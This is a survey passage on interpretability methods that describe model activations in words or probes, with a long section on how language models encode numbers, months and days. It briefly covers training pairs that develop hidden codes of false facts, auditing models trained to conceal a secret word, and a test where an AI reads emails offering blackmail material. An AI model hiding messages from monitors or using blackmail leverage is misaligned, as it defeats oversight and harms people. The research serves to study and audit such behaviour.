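A related objection is that training makes the result almost inevitable. Language models learn by predicting text, so anything useful they represent must eventually affect which words they produce. This could explain why concepts have directions that promote their words, but not why a model would use the same directions for intermediate steps it never puts into words. Nanda's suggested explanation is that many parts of a network need to use the same direction for "basketball", but almost any direction would do. Since some texts require the model to produce the word, training repeatedly favours the direction that promotes it, while other possibilities tend to cancel out. If this is right, training explains the finding without making it less real. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that models favour words internally because words are their only form of output.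 They predict that models that generate images could develop a visual equivalent, which a lens built only on vocabulary might miss.

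## Can a second model describe an activation in sentences?

A sentence can show how the concepts in an activation are related, unlike the list of words from a lens. Several methods therefore pass the activation to a second language model, called a verbalizer, which writes a description of it. The descriptions are easy to read, but language models can write fluent text that is false.

### Asking questions about an activation

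The simplest of these methods, Patchscopes (2024), needs no training. Researchers take an activation from one run of a model and insert it into another run, at a chosen position in a prompt such as "The name of the city is". They treat the model's continuation as a reading of the activation. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced later that year, trains a model for the task. They gave a chatbot an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They trained a copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", using the instruction as the source of the correct answers.

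Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million more varied training examples and called the resulting models activation oracles. Some examples asked about the chatbot's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the activation's position. The prompt contains one placeholder for each activation v. After the second layer, the method changes the placeholder's own vector h to

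h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

This gives the added activation the same length as h, so the oracle can read activations from different layers without separate adjustments.

One test of the oracles used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model, even though the oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On three of four such auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method.

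However, a question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can produce a plausible reply while using little information from the activation. Small changes in wording can also raise or lower an oracle's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that uses no questions. It trains two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and estimates the original activation as ĥ. The English text replaces a sparse autoencoder's list of feature strengths.

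An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a late layer in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start, for which the researchers cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Claude had seen only the text, so its summaries were informed guesses about the activations.

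Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each one earns the reward

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to the style it had after the warm start.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

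FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. For example, if always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 1.0 and the reconstructions give 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The actual FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To check the finished models for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

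These tests could miss a code that consists of false facts, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in small networks trained on artificial stories with known contents. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false statements. An independently trained reconstructor mostly ignored them, which suggests that each describing model and its reconstructor had developed their own code. Nobody has shown that the large models do this.

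### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

The reconstructor also lets researchers edit a description and test the effect on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and calculated

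Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

Taking this difference cancels the errors that the two reconstructions share. Steering along Δ at the line break worked about half the time. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit shows that the text can specify a direction that affects the model's output. It is weaker evidence that the original description correctly described a plan, because a direction built from the word "mouse" might just make that word more likely. In another experiment, which partly avoids this problem, the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. Steering with the difference made the model choose odd numbers more often.

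### Enough to identify, but not to explain

The main objection to the method is that a description can identify an activation without describing it truthfully. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description that makes two claims. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

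A false statement can even raise the reward. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), and the first part of the description alone leads to the reconstruction (0.9, 0.1), with a squared error of 0.02. If a true second part moves the reconstruction to (0.9, 0.2), the error rises to 0.05. If a false one moves it to (0.95, 0.1), the error falls to about 0.013, so training would favour the false description.

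The original study found some evidence that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Deleting true claims about the input text did more harm than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. We would expect both results if claims help reconstruction by being close to the right region of activation space, with true claims closest on average. The test also left out claims about what the model was doing with the information.

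Dingeto tested individual claims more directly by changing 1,517 of them, one at a time, in descriptions from a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test were equally sensitive to specific claims, the true figure would be about 7%. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend much more on the general subject than on the details.

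A good reconstruction can't establish that a description is true, though the description may still be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly accept this and treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods. Šekrst and Geld suggest a check based on the rabbit experiment. Researchers could change only the part of the description about what the activation does, reconstruct the activation from both versions, and steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score provides no support for that part of the description. If it does change, the effect of steering on the model's behaviour provides a separate test.

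### How many of the claims are false?

Claims about the input are the easiest to check, because researchers have the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims from the verbalizer's descriptions and compare them with the text to find confabulations, which are claims the text doesn't support. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name the dynasty correctly but add a king the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. But neighbouring activations share much of their content and could lead to the same mistake, so repetition isn't independent confirmation.

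*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) tested the four verbalizers that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the verbalizers' claims that a language model acting as judge could assess. These figures exclude predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation.

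Given only a description, a judge still chose the text's true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. It answered questions about properties such as topic, sentiment and tense with 79% to 86% accuracy.

A false claim can still be informative if only one detail is wrong. One source text read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The verbalizer described a sentence giving someone's "actual full name", but named the person as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. The names are wrong, but a judge could still tell that the text was about a person's real name. That is enough to choose the right continuation when the other nine options come from unrelated texts, but the description would mislead anyone who wanted to know which person the model was representing.

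### Why did confabulation rise?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce confabulation, but its rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues reran the recipe on three open models, confabulation increased. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims, and the share of the text they occupied, rose by up to 11 percentage points. Lek and colleagues attribute this to the fact that training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor. In the Jonn Hart example, an invented full name may lead to a closer reconstruction than the vague but true phrase "a person's name". As the verbalizer learns to use such details, the reconstruction can improve while more of the claims become false.

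This explains how confabulation can rise, but not why the original study found that it stayed flat. The two studies used different models, judges and measures, and nobody has run one study's test on the other's models. Part of the apparent conflict comes from how the newer study presents its results, because its strongest correlations with FVE, 0.78 to 0.96, are for an index that combines false claims with writing defects. The original study also found that the writing got worse. According to Lek and colleagues, separate work by Zhang and Turner found that claims became less plausible during training, which suggests that confabulation does increase, at least in some models.

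### Rewarding more than the best single guess

A true and informative description can also fail to raise the standard reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and it is correctly described as horizontal. The reconstructor must still output a single vector of length one. If it outputs (1, 0), its squared error is 0 or 4, with an average of 2. Without the description, the possible errors for the same output are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The description therefore does not improve the reward, even though it rules out half the possibilities.

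Lek and colleagues propose a method called Flow-NLA to correct this. It mixes the activation with random noise,

x = ah + bε, where a² + b² = 1

and gives the reconstructor both x and the description. The reconstructor then estimates the noise ε. The better its estimates over a range of noise levels, the higher the verbalizer's reward. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), and the noisy version, rescaled, is (0.55, 0.5). This is almost as close to (0, 1) as to (1, 0), so knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps.

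| Model | Training | Chose true continuation | False or unsupported claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 98.0% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard rerun | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 96.6% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard rerun | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
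| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard rerun | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA produced fewer false claims on all three models and lost little predictive value, but most of its claims were still false or unsupported. It mainly prevents false claims from increasing during training and does little about the errors present from the start. The example of the four directions explains why the standard reward misses some true information, but not why the new reward should make false claims less common. Flow-NLA doesn't compare the description with the source text either, so false but useful wording can still earn a reward.

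### Does a description reveal more than the input text?

Even a true description may only repeat what the model read. Information is privileged if it can be obtained only by examining the model's internals. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested verbalizers on factual questions from earlier studies, such as a country's currency. On Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA verbalizer averaged 64%, as did the same model when given the input text instead of activations. Patchscopes averaged 38%. The verbalizer could get the country's name only from the activations, but it could have supplied the currency from its own knowledge. The test therefore can't show whether the first model had retrieved the currency.

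Li and colleagues next trained models on biographies of invented people, whose details a verbalizer could not have learned beforehand. When the details matched what the names suggested, a LatentQA verbalizer identified a person's favourite board game 42% of the time. Accuracy fell to 1% when the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and was zero for all six kinds of detail when both the names and the details were made up. In a version with ten possible answers per question, a linear probe was right 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations contained some of the information. The probe had the easier task of choosing from a list, but verbalizers scored zero even after learning similar invented biographies.

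A related objection is that a verbalizer may recover the words near an activation and base its answer on them, which is called text inversion. Activation oracles are especially likely to do this, because more than half of their training examples ask for nearby words. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test with logic and maths problems that either included or left out a necessary fact. The test compared activations at 54 short stretches of text that were identical in both versions. At 53 of them, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. The activations at those words may not have contained the difference, which could explain some of the failures. But the oracle also did badly on simple arithmetic, where it predicted "the number 10" for problems with answers as different as −8369 and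 2408.

Text inversion can't explain every success. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of each of four open models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They gave the three copies identical prompts that contained none of these words. Anthropic's released verbalizers, without further training, named a copy's own word at 12–25% of the positions in the shared text, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

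This is clear evidence of privileged information, but it comes from a favourable case. Training a model to hint constantly at one word may add a large, steady signal to its activations, which would be easier to read than a concept that an ordinary model represents only briefly. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* makes a similar point about earlier successes with specially trained models.

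Verbalizers can also describe combinations of activations that no text produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) repeated the word arithmetic of "king" minus "man" plus "woman" with activations. The descriptions named the target word 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. To check whether the added word was just a strong hint, they looked at cases where its activation alone never led to the target. Descriptions of the combined vector still named the target 77–82% of the time. The verbalizer's learned word associations may have helped, but its descriptions clearly depended on the direction of the combined vector.

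### Making the answers easier to check

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on text the target model had written, improved the conversation data, supplied activations from more layers and changed how the oracle receives them. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, but the oracles became noticeably easier to use. Further training can also make oracles worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

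Another approach is to estimate how reliable each answer is. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to do this on the secret-word task. When the oracle wrote its answer freely, agreement among 20 sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence. Scoring a list of candidate words was more accurate and separated right from wrong answers better, but researchers must know the candidates in advance. Agreement can't reveal a consistent mistake, such as always answering "the number 10".

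*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to reconstruct a text from the activation without seeing any question, and another to answer the question from that text alone. This prevents the question from influencing the reconstruction. But the first model is trained to reconstruct the target model's input (text inversion), so the method is better suited to questions about what was in the input than to questions about what the target model inferred from it.

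*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose answers can be traced to specific concepts. At each token, the system reduces the activation to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts, and the model that answers questions receives only these. A researcher can then look up which concepts were active when the model gave an answer. When the question was whether a chatbot had inferred that its user was male, the relevant concepts included two labelled as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The researcher still has to rely on these labels, which are written automatically and can have the same kinds of errors as other automatic labels.

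The most demanding fix is to change the model under study, as Dingeto did by adding small linear predictors during training to keep chosen content readable in the activations. In a model with 160 million parameters, a separate probe could then tell a verbalizer's true claims about that content from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the change. The verbalizer still stated the content correctly less than half the time, and the method covers only content that the developers chose in advance.

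## How are numbers and other quantities encoded?

A label such as "apology" describes something that a text either contains or doesn't. A label for a quantity must also convey size, because a network that reads "27 kilometres" needs to represent how large the number is. The simplest possibility is a single direction, with larger numbers further along it. Researchers have found such directions, but they have also found numbers arranged on circles, helices and more complicated curves, sometimes in the same activations.

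### Three codes for the number 27

If numbers are encoded along a straight line, 27 could sit at position 27 or at position log₂ 27, which is about 4.75. On the logarithmic scale, pairs of numbers with the same ratio are the same distance apart, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose a circle for each decimal digit instead. The digit t lies at the point

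(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Each digit is a point on its own circle. Raising a digit by one turns its point by 36 degrees, so 9 is next to 0. For 27, the last digit, 7, is at 252 degrees on its circle, and the tens digit, 2, is at 72 degrees on another.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine a line with circles. They model the activation for a number a as

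h(a) = C × (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …)

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together with a itself, that makes nine numbers, which the table of weights C places in activation space. Each pair of waves traces a circle, and the line stretches the circles into a helix. The circle with period 10 is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the last digit. The circle with period 100 turns by 3.6 degrees at every step, whereas the circle for the tens digit jumps by 36 degrees at every tenth step.

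| Number | log₂ | Last digit | Tens digit | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 4.75 | 252° | 72° | 97.2° |
| 28 | 4.81 | 288° | 72° | 100.8° |
| 37 | 5.21 | 252° | 108° | 133.2° |

The numbers 27 and 37 have the same last-digit angle but clearly different magnitudes, while 28 is close to 27 on both measures. If a direction gave the same reading for 27 and 37 but a different one for 28, "ends in 7" would be a better label for it than "magnitude".

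Levy and Geva started from the mistakes models make. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. If the model encoded numbers as positions along a line, noise would mostly produce answers close to the correct one.

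### Magnitude or digits?

The best evidence that models encode a number's magnitude along a direction comes from Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026). In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, they trained linear probes to predict the log₂ of numbers from a model's activations. On artificial questions about which of two numbers is larger, the best probe for Mistral-7B reached an R² above 0.998, where 1 means perfect prediction. For numbers in arXiv papers, a probe trained on such papers reached only 0.51, and the median error rose from 2.3% to 19%. Numbers in papers play many different roles, and the model may store their magnitudes along different directions.

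Even on the artificial questions, the direction depended on how the number was written. A probe trained on ordinary decimals reached an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. The label "how large" would therefore be too broad for either probe's direction.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compares distances between activations instead of training a probe. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between every pair. In Llama's best layers, these distances had a rank correlation of 0.93–0.96 with the differences between the numbers' logarithms, compared with 0.51–0.69 for the differences between the numbers themselves. Log-magnitude explained 55–63% of the variation in the distances, and the number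 of digits explained 8–15%. Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but less important than magnitude.

This comparison provides little evidence about digit circles. 27 and 93 have the same number of digits, so the number of digits doesn't measure which digits a number contains. Last-digit circles would also have been hard to detect, because 16 of the 17 tested numbers that are 10 or larger end in 0.

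Probes that look for digits are good at recovering exact numbers. Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each digit on numbers up to 2,000 and tested it on numbers left out of training. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20%. In Llama, any number up to 999 is one token, so the circular patterns found for its digits can't simply reflect separate tokens for the digits.

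*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) compared four probes on the input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. Each probe assumed a different encoding: linear, logarithmic, binary or a sum of waves. The wave probe was the most accurate, and it identified numbers it hadn't been trained on almost perfectly in nearly all the models. All the probes scored zero when the researchers shuffled the vectors, so they weren't flexible enough to fit arbitrary arrangements.

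Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended this to every layer of six models from the Llama, Phi and OLMo families, using numbers in ordinary text. Wave probes were usually more than 90% accurate, and most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers. In a small Llama model, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial arithmetic, but probes trained on the arithmetic transferred poorly to ordinary text.

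The choice of tool can change the conclusion. A language model splits a very large number into several tokens, and the activation at the last token may also contain information about the earlier ones. Štefánik and colleagues' wave probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy. The tuned lens recovered earlier tokens at most about half the time, so a researcher using only the lens would have concluded that much of this information was missing.

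### One code, many successful probes

Several of these probes can succeed on the same activations. Suppose a network gives each of the numbers 1 to 4 its own perpendicular direction, so that 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0), 2 is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The probe (1, 2, 3, 4) then gives the magnitude, (0, 1, 1.58, 2) gives its base-2 logarithm, and (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Yet the activations for the four numbers are all equally far apart, so they do not lie on a line. A successful linear probe shows that a dot product can recover the quantity, but not that the network stores it along that direction.

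In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in each line of fixed-width text so that it can break the line in time. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. They did not lie along a single direction, even though a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

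A curve is a compromise between two simpler codes. On a single line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, while a separate direction for each of 150 counts would take up too much of the space. Ten learned dictionary features together covered the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. A label giving one of these ranges could be accurate but would describe only a section of the curve.

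Cacioli uses a similar argument to reconcile his results with earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who concluded from linear probes that models encode numbers linearly. A smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can do well on it. Studies also define success differently. An error of 2.3% on 570 is about 13, which is small enough for estimating magnitude but too large for identifying the last digit. A magnitude probe and a digit probe can therefore both score very well without either describing the whole code.

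### The same spikes, but no digits

Researchers often look for circles with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on repeat at each period. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a spike at period 10 can appear even when the network does not represent the last digit at all.

They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text through a running memory, on the same 10 billion tokens. Both had about 300 million parameters, and the input vectors of both had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The LSTM's spike at period 10 was the larger one. Fu and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the last digit and scored them with

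κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

where T is the number of classes, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The transformer scored 0.85, which means about 87% accuracy, while the LSTM scored about 0.

The size of a spike depends only on how far apart the average vectors for the ten digits are, not on how much the numbers that share a digit vary among themselves. Suppose a one-dimensional code represents each number as its last digit plus B times the rest of the number. With B = 0.01, 27 becomes 7.02, 37 becomes 7.03 and 28 becomes 8.02, so the last digits are easy to separate. With B = 3, 27 becomes 7 + 6 = 13, but 34 also becomes 4 + 9 = 13. The averages for the digits 7 and 4 still differ by 3, so the spike is the same size even though the code no longer separates the digits. Fu and colleagues prove that a spike of any size can occur even when the digits can be separated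 with accuracy barely above chance.

The spikes are easy to learn because they already exist in the text. Fu and colleagues found them in counts of how often each number occurs, without using a network. When they replaced every number in the training text with a random one drawn at the same overall frequencies, a transformer still developed the spikes, but probes on it performed no better than chance. When they moved the numbers from one text into another, keeping their order but breaking their connection with the surrounding words, κ for the last digit fell from 0.85 to 0.29. Separable digits therefore depend partly on learning which numbers go with which words. They also depend on the architecture, because the LSTM learned them too once it had residual connections like a transformer's.

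This weakens one of Štefánik and colleagues' arguments for a universal code, that eight models shared the same 63 strongest periods. Models could share these periods without representing digits in a usable way. The accuracy of the team's probes on unseen numbers is much better evidence, because the LSTM's vectors would probably have failed that test.

### Changing a number inside the model

Levy and Geva tested whether a model uses digit circles by editing them. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and turned one digit's point halfway round its circle, which should raise or lower the digit by 5. Turning the tens digit of 375, for example, should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 10–15% of the time, and about half of its answers were close to it. Editing a magnitude direction to produce a particular number succeeded less than 1% of the time.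 The circles affect the answer, but the low rate of exact answers suggests that the model also stores the number in another form or had copied it elsewhere before the edit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They took an addition problem, changed its first number, and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation. Using the circles without the line raised it by 6.8, so the line contributed little. A polynomial with equally many terms raised it by only 3.1, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect.

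One proposal is that models add numbers by adding angles, like turning the hand of a clock. For 27 + 5, the last digits, 7 and 5, have angles of 252 and 180 degrees. These sum to 432 degrees, or 72 degrees after a full turn, the angle for 2, which is the last digit of 32. At the position where the model gives its answer, a helix for the sum described the activations well. But the helix did worse than a general nine-dimensional summary of the activations on multiplication by 1.5, integer division and a simple equation, so models may use other number codes for those tasks.

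Steering can also correct arithmetic mistakes. Štefánik and colleagues moved activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer, which fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Because the researchers supplied the answer and chose the best strength for each layer, the result shows that later layers can use the pattern, but not that the model had computed the answer itself.

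Kadlčík and colleagues made a smaller repair that didn't provide the answer. Their probe misread the input vectors for four numbers in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Adjusting these vectors to fit the wave pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%. But good arithmetic doesn't require clean waves. The wave probe did badly on OLMo 2 32B, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

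Magnitude can be read most accurately in one layer but have more effect on the answer in another. Cacioli changed the magnitude component while Llama compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". This affected the answer about four times as much as changes along random directions in an early layer, but only 1.2 times as much in the layer where distances between activations best matched a logarithmic scale. With 26 numbers and 4,096 entries per activation, many different directions fit perfectly, so the later layer may use a magnitude direction that he didn't test.

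### The days of the week

Some quantities are naturally cyclic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits where it can be vertically. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently.

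Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". When Engels and colleagues moved the representation of the starting day to another day's point on the circle and averaged out the rest of the activation, the answer changed almost as much as if they had replaced the whole activation. GPT-2 also represents the days on a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having the circle isn't enough to do the task.

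*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and only later converting 14 to February. It does not use the seemingly natural method of moving around a circle of months, where August is at 240 degrees and six more months add 180, which leads to 60 degrees, or February.

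To show this, they copied part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, tended to produce 14 and never produced a month. Copying from questions that both had the answer March, but had sums of 3 and 15, produced different numbers. The circle for the answer month appeared only in layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition at layer 18.

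In that layer, 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to the addition. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, matching the waves in the number code. Engels and colleagues' result still holds for the starting day, whose circle carries information that the model needs. But the label "day of the week" doesn't describe how the model uses that information to calculate.

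Positions between the days on the circle are also easy to misinterpret. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

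Gupta and colleagues then steered the model halfway towards the next day before it predicted the hour of an event, which changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along a direction outside the circle's plane, computed from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation mostly moved towards the circle's centre instead of along the arc between them. "Which of the seven days" is therefore a better label than "time of the week". The same may not be true of quantities that vary continuously, such as colour, which they did not test.

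Gurnee and colleagues tested the character-count curve more directly. At a point where the line contained 42 characters, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they replaced only the part within the curve's six dimensions. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

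### Why a readable number may not reach the answer

Models can get number questions wrong even when a probe finds the right answer in their activations. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" A linear probe trained on the activations identified the larger number 94–99% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50–70% of the time. Two of the models almost always chose the second number.

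Part of the gap arises because the classifiers had many training examples, while the models had one example in the prompt. After fine-tuning on the task, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, compared with the classifiers' average of 96%. Adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised the models' accuracy further, to 95%. The information in the activations was therefore useful for answering, but the original models mostly didn't use it.

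It is also unclear how much of the comparison the models made themselves. If an activation contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear classifier can subtract one from the other even if the model never does. That subtraction would be difficult for 570 and 580, because their logarithms differ by only 0.025 and the magnitude probe's median error is about 0.033. In four of the seven models, the classifier did much better on close pairs than probes that estimated the magnitudes or their ratio, which suggests that those models had made the comparison internally.

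Cacioli found a similar gap for durations and distances. The models' activations for these quantities were arranged by logarithm as clearly as those for plain numbers, but the models compared the quantities no better than chance. The questions mixed units, and "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" had different representations, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the durations. Either way, "duration" would be too broad a label for a direction that depends on the unit.

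Feucht and colleagues investigated one such failure in Llama, which often gets questions like "What month is twenty months after October?" wrong. For questions the model had answered incorrectly, they copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary sum. The model then gave the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of trials. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

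## What if no word fits what the network represents?

A direction's label is usually a word, a phrase or a sentence. Sometimes no label fits, for one of four reasons. The concept may need a phrase when the method allows only a single token. It may have an exact description but no everyday name. It may be a regularity that humans haven't noticed. Or the direction may be an artefact of the method, with no content to describe.

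### Phrases, bookkeeping and a strange move

The Jacobian lens can only show single tokens, so the best it can show for "photosynthesis" is "phot". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports tests in which this lens found hidden steps much less often as the words got longer, while the template lens did about equally well with words of one to four tokens.

Another method, the oracle lens, produces whole phrases, which helps when the only obstacle is that a label must be a single word. One model writes ten short phrases for an activation, and another turns each phrase into a direction. Training rewards phrases whose directions add up to something close to the activation. In a test where an AI system reads emails that give it material for blackmail, one of the phrases was "personal leverage over him". The phrases accounted for 31% of the activations' variance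 on average, after an adjustment for how activations normally vary.

Other directions can be described exactly, but have no word of their own because nobody has needed one. Claude has one SAE feature for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another for the variable in a program loop that counts down. A long label works well for these, and researchers can test it in the usual ways.

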